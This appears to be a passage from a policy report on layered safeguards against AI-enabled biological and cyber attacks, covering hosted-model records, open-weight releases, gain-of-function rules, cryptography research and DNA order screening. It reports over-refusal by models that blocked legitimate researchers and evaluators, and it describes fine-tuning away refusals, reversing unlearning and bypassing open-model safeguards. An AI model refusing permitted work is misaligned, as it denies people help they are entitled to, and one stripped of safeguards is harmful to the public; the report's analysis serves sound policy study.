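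Weber argues that the United States must deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because those countries continue to develop banned biological weapons. This is a serious argument for strict rules in a few countries, but it doesn't justify excluding scientists in most of the world. Broad exclusion also makes attackers harder to detect, because more honest scientists without approved access will use resellers, and attackers will be harder to tell apart from them. An expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the five cases could have been legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

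Wrongful refusals can do harm even when a weaker model answers instead. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A company is likely to notice this harm less than a case of misuse, because nobody files an incident report when a drug project takes an extra month. Safeguards can also hinder outside testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because they did not want Anthropic to store them.

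### Records and privacy

Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider checks prompts and answers automatically and then discards them. They include banks, law firms and drug companies, which often have strict rules about who may see their information. But without records, a provider can't look back over several weeks to find a pattern of misuse. The chikungunya platform had used such a service to hide its customers' conversations.

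In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that use its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees cannot normally read these conversations. A few approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

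These protections are sensible, but customers must still trust Anthropic's staff and security. Stored conversations can leak, and a court can demand them. A scientist's conversations may include an unpublished idea or a whole grant application. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and worried about losing business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

OpenAI didn't follow, and in August 2026 it announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for signs of misuse across related conversations. The records can stay on the customer's computers, or OpenAI can store them encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal but not the conversations.

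Anthropic then announced a similar plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses can keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find the staff to deal with them.

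Sending alerts to the customer should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's access key or an employee has gone rogue, because the bank will want to stop them. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, or a reseller who makes money from the attacker, because the alert then goes to someone who should not get it. OpenAI's design avoids this problem because the signal reaches the provider. But most alerts about rare misuse are false, and it will be hard for OpenAI to tell which ones matter without reading the conversations.

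While it prepared the new system, Anthropic partly reversed its 30-day rule. Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 without leaving records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had zero data retention can do the same with Mythos 5.2. For now, some customers can use very capable models without anyone keeping the records that Anthropic considers necessary to detect sophisticated attacks, so it matters a great deal how carefully Anthropic chooses them.

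Neither company's new system covers ordinary consumer accounts. Anthropic already keeps consumers' conversations, and OpenAI left its consumer settings unchanged. So a lone novice with a personal subscription is easier to investigate than a trained group that sets up a convincing company and qualifies for business privacy.

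## Open-weight models: which layers still apply after release

A provider can filter requests, keep records and ban accounts only while a model runs on computers the provider controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model privately, and the developer can't apply these controls to those copies. It also can't recall the copies if someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.

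Users can also change the model. Its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge, so fine-tuning (brief extra training) can remove the refusals and leave most of the knowledge. Many attackers wouldn't have to do this themselves. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned numerous open models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

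Large open-weight models are harder to run privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can filter and record requests. But an attacker can choose a host that doesn't, or rent hardware and run the model directly. Some strong models are also much smaller. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it needs roughly a tenth of the memory.

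### What remains of each layer

| Layer | What a release takes away | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Any practical way to withdraw the model | Prohibitions on the attack itself; developers' duties before release |
| Evaluation | The chance to fix or withdraw the model after a late finding | Tests before release; later tests that warn defenders |
| Hosted safeguards | Filters, records and bans on every private copy | Safeguards at companies that choose to host the model with them |
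| Research oversight | Little | Review of experiments in the laboratories it covers |
| Synthesis screening | Little | Checks on orders and customers |
| Financial controls | Payment records from the AI provider | Records of spending on materials, equipment and rented computers |
| Detection | Tips from the AI provider | Police work, disease surveillance, monitoring of networks |
| Response | Nothing | Treatment, vaccines and repair |

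A biological attacker with a private copy of the best open model still has to obtain materials, grow an organism and avoid the notice of suppliers and police, whereas a cyber attacker may need only computers and a target. Publishing a model that is good at hacking therefore removes one of the few obstacles a cyber attacker faces before the victim's own defences.

Releasing an open-weight model also makes the safeguards on hosted models less useful. A filter on a hosted model can only deny attackers capabilities that the best open model lacks, so its value depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

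### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the general gap between open and closed models on December 3, 2026. It defines an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was the best American open model and trailed by about six months. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

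For misuse, the gap between open and closed models in particular dangerous skills matters more than the gap in general capability. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two on hacking. The models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also attacked simulated company networks from start to finish without help. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier, but on the networks it only matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 on a separate index.

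AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed on December 8. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so by this measure the gap was still about five months.

| Measured by | Date | Skill | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Ergo | 175 days at release |
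| Epoch AI | 2026 average | General | The best at each time | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The measured lag of open models depends partly on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may be because developers tune their models to well-known tests, in which case public benchmarks would understate the lag.

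Even if open-weight models stay equally far behind closed ones, the models anyone can download can become much more capable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, given 41 known browser flaws, never produced an attack that took full control, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that in the December tests, K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, completed the whole attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Each success cost about $42. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. But the simulated networks had no human defenders, and neither model got through the hardest one.

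### What defenders can do with the time

The lag gives defenders a few months between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its free availability without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this period in April 2026 by giving a limited group of trusted defenders Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. By September, the researchers judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind.

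Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 developed attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A company that takes weeks to deliver a fix, or a hospital that takes a year to install one, could lose most of the benefit of a five-month lag.

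Developers have their strongest models for some time before the public does. If they share what they learn with defenders during that time, defenders may also have longer to prepare than the estimates suggest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that some time in 2027 open models will match the best closed models of late 2026, which gives organisations a rough deadline.

AISI cautions against applying its estimate to other skills, and no comparable figure exists for help with biological weapons. If the lag for biological weapons were also about five months, defenders could do much less in that time. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but a new vaccine usually takes years to develop. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.

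### Measures before release

Developers can do little after release, so most of their useful decisions come before it. One is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. A user can restore a suppressed skill with a little fine-tuning, but knowledge the model never acquired takes more work to add. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering the data prevents misuse of open models more robustly than later changes do. "Unlearning", for instance, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but researchers have reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

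*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's comparison of a model with and without such filtering, which is rare among published work. Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising during training and traced the rise to security material in the training text and security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open release, it removed both and kept ordinary programming. It then tested whether each version could write working attacks for recently disclosed software flaws, allowing three attempts per flaw.

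The version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would hardly hinder an attacker who can try several flaws. Moonshot had built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, so the model may have kept relevant knowledge from earlier training. A stricter filter might do more, but it could also make the model worse at writing and repairing software, which is what most customers pay for, because those skills overlap heavily with the ones needed to attack it.

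Filtering training data may suit biology better, because help with a dangerous pathogen depends more on specific facts that other users rarely need. Virologists and vaccine researchers would lose the most. A filtered model could still use a scientific paper that a user gives it, so filtering raises the expertise an attacker needs but doesn't make the model useless to them.

Developers can also stage a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, which had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, held back the weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners worked with the model. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights. A delay lets a developer fix problems while it still can, but two weeks is too short for others to repair much software.

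Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, according to Baptista and Chen. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but AISI found a similar weakness in another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task and then did it when testers asked again.

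The last option is to withhold the weights, either permanently or until some condition is met. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with a June model is consistent with that. A rule of staying behind public closed models limits how fast open models spread new abilities, but not how dangerous those abilities can be. If closed models keep improving, a developer can follow the rule and still release an extremely dangerous model a few months after closed-model developers have built a comparable one.

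Withholding a model also does little if someone else publishes an equivalent one. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot in China, Mistral in France (Large 4) and Amazon in the United States all released open-weight models, and no single government could have stopped all three.

### The dispute over release

Supporters of openness start with what people can do with a model they hold themselves. A hospital can run it without sending patient data to a provider. A researcher can study its internal workings, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's. A business can rely on it for years without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Martin reports, for example, that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A defender in Brazil or India who had depended on it would have had to find a replacement quickly.

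Open models are also cheaper, which helps small teams and puts pressure on the few companies that lead the field. Using advertised prices, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and a comparable closed model cost $15.17, on tasks that both models always solved. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a handful of companies should not control those tools. Moonshot makes a similar point about old programs that rarely get a security review.

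They also argue that each release adds little risk. Attackers already have textbooks, hacking tools and earlier open models, and some can use hosted models through stolen accounts. In the largest laboratory trial in biology, even unfiltered models did not significantly change novices' results on the main measure, though the trial used models from 2025.

People who favour restriction reply that a release is permanent, so developers must judge a model's dangers correctly before it is widely used. They can also point out that, according to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This harm differs in kind from a mass attack, but it shows that criminals will exploit models that nobody can monitor. Small added risks can also build up over many releases.

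After GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and would benefit commercially from restrictions on open ones. Moonshot and Z.ai benefit from a reputation for openness, but neither side's interests make its arguments wrong.

For hacking, delaying open release by several months seems easier to justify than either releasing immediately or banning release permanently. Software makers would have more time to fix vulnerabilities. Small defenders would get the benefits of openness later, but early access for some of them could reduce that disadvantage. Several leading developers would have to delay, because otherwise everyone would get the capability as soon as the most permissive one released it. In biology, the evidence that models help people in the laboratory is weaker,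 but a mistake could be far worse, so filtering out the most hazardous material seems sensible even for developers who publish everything else.

### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

A useful experiment would measure what a release adds by comparing people who have the new open model, with its safeguards removed, to people who have the internet and the best older open model. A second comparison, to people who have only the internet, would show how much risk had built up over earlier releases. Hacking tests should use networks with active defenders, and biology tests should have participants do real laboratory work with harmless substitutes.

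Investigators could also record which models criminals use. Restricting open weights would achieve little if serious attackers mostly rely on stolen accounts at hosted services, but the case for it becomes much stronger if they turn to open models after hosted ones refuse them. AI companies can see and publish misuse of their own services, but developers have no record of how private copies of their models are used, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that open models are safe.

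Security teams could count the flaws they found and fixed with open models and say whether a hosted model would have worked too. A large number would support Z.ai's argument, particularly if the fixes reached users before attackers exploited the flaws.

Developers who filter their training data could pay outsiders to try to restore the skill that filtering removed, then publish how much time and money this took. If it takes an afternoon and a few hundred dollars, filtering will stop almost nobody. If it takes specialists, rare data and a million dollars, the filtered model could be reasonably safe to release where novices and small groups are the concern, though a state could still afford the work.

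## Research oversight: review of dangerous experiments and tools

Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids its developer's filters but still needs a laboratory to turn a biological idea into something harmful. In many laboratories, a funder or safety committee can stop a dangerous experiment before it starts. Few attackers would submit their plans for review, so research oversight reduces misuse mainly by limiting what honest scientists create and publish, which a thief, rogue employee or journal reader could otherwise use.

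Most of the controversy is about gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often occur naturally, and many that scientists induce are harmless. The dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. These experiments can show which natural strains to watch and help with vaccines, but they can also produce a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature.

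### Two years of changing American rules

In May 2024 the US government published a policy on federally funded research that people could easily misuse or that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A project needed review if it involved a pathogen or toxin covered by the policy and was expected to produce a result such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. The investigator flagged the project, a committee at the institution assessed it, and the funding agency decided whether to pay for it and on what terms. The riskiest projects also went to the agency's parent department, which could support them if the benefits justified the risks.

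The policy would have taken effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared plans and procedures for the original policy. According to a University of Maine notice, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest until new rules arrived.

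The order allowed 120 days to write those rules, but the White House took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, gave agencies until mid-October to set up an independent review panel and until mid-November to issue guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stay paused until the panel and the guidance are both in place. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance by early December, so scientists with borderline projects probably still had no way to get them approved.

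### How a project comes under review

The new policy applies to research with any biological agent that could lead to one of seven results:

1. The agent becomes more harmful.
2. It disrupts a useful immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It resists treatment or prevention, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
5. It infects different species or tissues.
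6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. Scientists recreate an agent that had been eradicated or gone extinct.

The first result includes creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Covering any agent has an advantage over using a fixed list, because a list cannot include organisms that AI models have not yet designed.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This condition largely determines which research is covered, since scientists often change which species a virus infects, for example to study it in mice. But people can disagree about what might cause such a surge. Reviewers are also supposed to weigh any contribution to vaccines and drugs against the possible harm, but the policy gives no method for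 doing so.

Investigators must first decide, and state in writing, whether their project meets or potentially meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A project potentially meets it if experts would give one of the seven results more than a trivial chance. A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the investigator compare risks and benefits. If a federal agency is considering the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The independent panel then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides.

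The panel must make sure that the experiment will not be dangerous gain-of-function research, because agencies can't fund that at all. This ban is the biggest change from the 2024 policy, which allowed such work after a stricter review.

The plan can require changes to the experiment, limits on who enters the laboratory, better cybersecurity and a warning to journals before the scientists submit a paper. The institution's committee checks compliance at least once a year. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

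Investigators and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be excluded from life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to payment. A false statement could therefore expose them to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

Those penalties matter because the system relies heavily on investigators to describe their own work. The panel may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous, so at least three-quarters are not randomly audited each year. The agency also reads the statements for projects it might fund, but it relies mostly on the scientists' own descriptions. An investigator could deliberately mislead the agency or fail to see how an experiment might go wrong.

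### Public money and private laboratories

Unlike the American policy, which works through funding, Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act applies whoever pays for the work. Since 2015, it has required almost anyone who works with a human pathogen above the lowest risk group to have a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada.

| Who does the work | American policy of July 2026 | Canadian licence for covered pathogens |
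|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded laboratory | Ban on dangerous work, review of borderline work | Required |
| Privately funded project at a university that also gets federal life-science money | University must assess it and report risky work yearly, but no ban | Required |
| Company with no public money | Encouraged to run similar checks | Required |
| Amateur | No binding duty | Required |
| Foreign laboratory with public money from the country concerned | No money in countries of concern, extra checks for risky work elsewhere | Outside the law |
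| Foreign laboratory without such money | No duty | Outside the law |
| Anyone working only on a computer | Not prohibited unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved | Not required |

The United States does have one important rule that doesn't depend on funding. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who holds one of about 60 listed pathogens and toxins must register and pass a security check. Some experiments on them, such as making a pathogen resistant to a useful drug, also need approval. But a company may need no federal approval to modify an unlisted virus with its own money.

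In Canada the same company would need a licence, a biological safety officer and a system for reporting accidents. Inspectors could visit, and staff handling the most dangerous agents would need security clearance. This closes much of the American gap for private laboratories. It does less about amateurs, because inspectors can't visit a garage laboratory that nobody has reported. It also requires a lot of paperwork from hospitals and universities that pose little risk.

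The White House acknowledges in its policy that only Congress can stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all American organisations. An interagency group is supposed to explore options for private research. The Risky Research Review Act, one of the bills before Congress, would create an independent review board, but it would also control only federal funding.

Neither country can review experiments elsewhere that it doesn't fund. Anthropic found users in blocked countries working on chikungunya and bird flu projects that would have drawn close attention in an American grant application. The American policy did not apply to these projects because they had no American funding.

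### Biological tools and data

The July policy doesn't require review when American scientists use AI to design a new virus. It applies only once a funding proposal includes plans to make the virus. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. It is reasonable to treat software more leniently than experiments, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone and the same tools help people develop drugs. But if scientists publish a design before anyone proposes an experiment, the review comes too late to keep the design from others.

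The tools themselves get even less review. Tom Inglesby, quoted by Gounder, points out that no US government policy requires developers to assess biological AI models for national security risks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments.

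One proposal is to set capability thresholds for biological tools, as AI companies do for their general-purpose models. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, by Lee and five RAND colleagues (2026), sets out such an "if-then" framework, linking hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses, including preparations before a threshold is reached. For example, if a tool could reliably predict how a virus might escape current vaccines, its developer might limit it to verified users while health agencies began work on better vaccines.

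If governments set risk thresholds beforehand, they could act without starting a new debate after each advance. Today they often can't, because the field has produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, as *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports from interviews with experts. It may also be hard to show that a tool has crossed a threshold. The clearest way to check a prediction that a change would make a virus more dangerous is to make the virus, which the rules are meant to prevent. Testers can use harmless substitutes, but these may behave differently. Current models predict the effects of viral mutations poorly in cases unlike their training data, so there may still be time to set some thresholds before tools reach them.

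Another proposal, tiered access to data, would keep most biological data open and restrict the small part that would teach a model most about making pathogens dangerous. The main concern is data linking a virus's genetic sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Approved researchers could analyse such data on secure computers without taking a copy away.

Experience with Evo 2, an open AI model trained on genomes, shows why access to data matters. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on publicly available sequences from human viruses. Nobody can withdraw those sequences, but funders could restrict new measurements of what particular mutations do. Many of these measurements will come from laboratories that funders already oversee,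 so a rule covering them could be cheaper to enforce than controls on every tool.

Under managed access, providers of the tools would check users and refuse some requests, as providers of hosted models do. Teran describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design through websites, mostly for commercial reasons. Others, such as Isomorphic Labs, keep their latest models for their own use. That may prevent some misuse, but also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the models can do.

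Many good tools, however, remain open. The University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software. A university group might struggle to pay for the computers and staff needed to vet thousands of users, and if it did vet them, some would switch to another open tool. Access controls can also fail. Teran cites reports that people gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although Anthropic had limited it to vetted partners.

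Restricting new hazardous data and the few tools that cross a high threshold seems more practical than requiring approval for all biological AI. Most users would notice no difference, and reviewers could spend their time on the work most likely to help an attacker.

### Scientists' objections

Some critics of the July policy want strict oversight but doubt that this version will provide it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, said the policy could be both too lax and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

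The projects paused since 2025 give some support to these worries. Huxiu counts 40 of them, about half on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others involved antibodies rather than changes to a pathogen. Such work could still be risky, but it is very different from research on the pandemic viruses that prompted most of the concern.

The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Defenders of the ban can reply that monitoring natural infections also shows which strains to watch, without creating new ones. The amount of useful knowledge lost to the ban therefore depends on the experiment, which is an argument for letting a panel approve exceptional cases.

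Oversight also takes money and time. By mid-January 2027, every institution with federal life-science funding must have a review committee, a responsible official and annual training. A large university can spread this cost over hundreds of projects, but a small college with two relevant grants can't. A 90-day review may be longer than a student or temporary researcher can wait. Because a missed warning sign could lead to a five-year funding ban, cautious scientists may report harmless work or leave the field.

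Restrictions on publication and data make errors harder to find, because other scientists can't repeat an experiment or reanalyse its results if the important details are secret. Clear examples of permitted and prohibited experiments would make the rules less vague, and a quick, free way to get advice would help small laboratories. The loss of openness is harder to fix, because a restriction on dangerous details can work only if most people can't see them.

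### More laboratories and more accidents

GovAI argues that the debate has focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to increase the amount and speed of biological work and bring in people with little safety training. GovAI therefore wants policymakers to give more weight to biosafety (preventing accidents) alongside biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate release).

In a hypothetical example, 100 established laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, so together they average one a year. If AI helps 50 inexperienced laboratories start similar work, each with a 4% chance, the average rises to three a year. Two of those three would occur at the new laboratories, which make up a third of the total.

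Accidents also happen in weapons programmes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A small group trying to make a weapon might have a similar accident, possibly with an agent that spreads from person to person. Deterring the group from attacking would not prevent such an accident unless the group also stopped working on the weapon.

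GovAI proposes that people who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities should first show that they meet biosafety standards. It also wants a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, and it wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider safety. Automated laboratories where AI directs the experiments would need physical containment and agreed conditions for stopping work. A laboratory that tracks its materials is more likely to notice a theft.

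NIH is already moving some way in this direction. Its biosafety guidelines, nearly 50 years old, cover genetic engineering. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens. NIH's summary of the changes (2026) lists a written assurance from each institution and reports of any incident in a high-containment laboratory.

But the draft would apply only to institutions that NIH supports, so it would miss many of the newcomers GovAI worries about. Safety certificates would miss hobbyists who use open models. Free training and advice could reach some of them, as long as they can ask for help without risking punishment.

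GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against deliberate attacks, not a substitute for them. Most laboratory accidents harm few people, while an attacker may choose an agent because it spreads. Spending on accident prevention will do the most to prevent catastrophes if it goes first to laboratories that handle contagious agents.

### Cryptography

Research done outside a laboratory can also be dangerous. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly without a secret key. A researcher who finds a shortcut helps defenders, who can switch to another method, but also helps anyone who wants to read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

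Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two advances made with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES.

The companies handled later findings more cautiously. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

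Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request from the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. But on December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement did not mention a pause.

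Part of the case for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal while banks, hospitals and governments replaced vulnerable systems. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them later, so replacing a system doesn't protect everything it has already sent.

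Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, defends stress-testing as a way to strengthen cryptography (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). According to the joint statement, she also argues against slowing legitimate research because that won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She wants organisations to prepare faster and build defences they can adapt, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

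Her argument is strong here because a replacement already exists and early warning gives people a reason to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Continuing the research while keeping the most useful details secret seems better than a general pause, if the companies can protect those details.

The same argument is weaker for gain-of-function research. A mathematical flaw exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but an enhanced virus may not exist until a scientist makes it, and it can then escape from the laboratory.

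A government request can cover private, purely computational work, which the July policy on biology mostly does not cover. But the biology policy's definitions, deadlines and penalties are published, so scientists can criticise them. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions were sensible, and a foreign laboratory doing the same research can ignore them.

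## Screening of DNA orders and laboratory services

Synthesis screening can stop people other layers miss, such as someone who downloaded an open-weight model or works in a private laboratory that no funder reviews. Building or altering a pathogen usually means buying synthetic DNA or RNA, and the seller can check the order whichever AI model the customer used.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper, argues that synthetic DNA is currently the best place to block a biological weapon. Its writers have an interest in that conclusion because they work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. But their comparison was unusually broad. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other points of control, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order includes the sequence, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing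 about the buyer's purpose. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, and only about 200 companies sell it. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

### From order to delivery

When a laboratory orders a gene, the seller's software compares it with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The American framework of 2024 initially set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides (the chemical "letters" of DNA), and its replacement sets it at 50. The lower minimum covers orders that the higher one left out, but a shorter piece gives less evidence of which organism it came from. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives and vaccine researchers often need the pathogens' own sequences.

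The seller also has to decide whether to trust the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes a consensus, which emerged in 2024 and 2025, that sellers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, they should also verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it. When an order comes through a reseller or other intermediary, they should screen the person who will end up with the material.

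Much of customer screening is still manual. A reviewer looks up the customer's publications, employer and any sanctions, and may have to ask the customer for an explanation. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so reviewing a one-time customer could cost 7% to 20% of the price with human review, but less than 2% with AI assistance.

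If the reviewer still has doubts, the seller can refuse the order, but the customer can try another company. Reporting and record-keeping make that riskier for the customer. Under the new American policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and sellers will report concerns they can't resolve. Sellers must also keep records for at least eight years, so investigators could trace material long after the sale.

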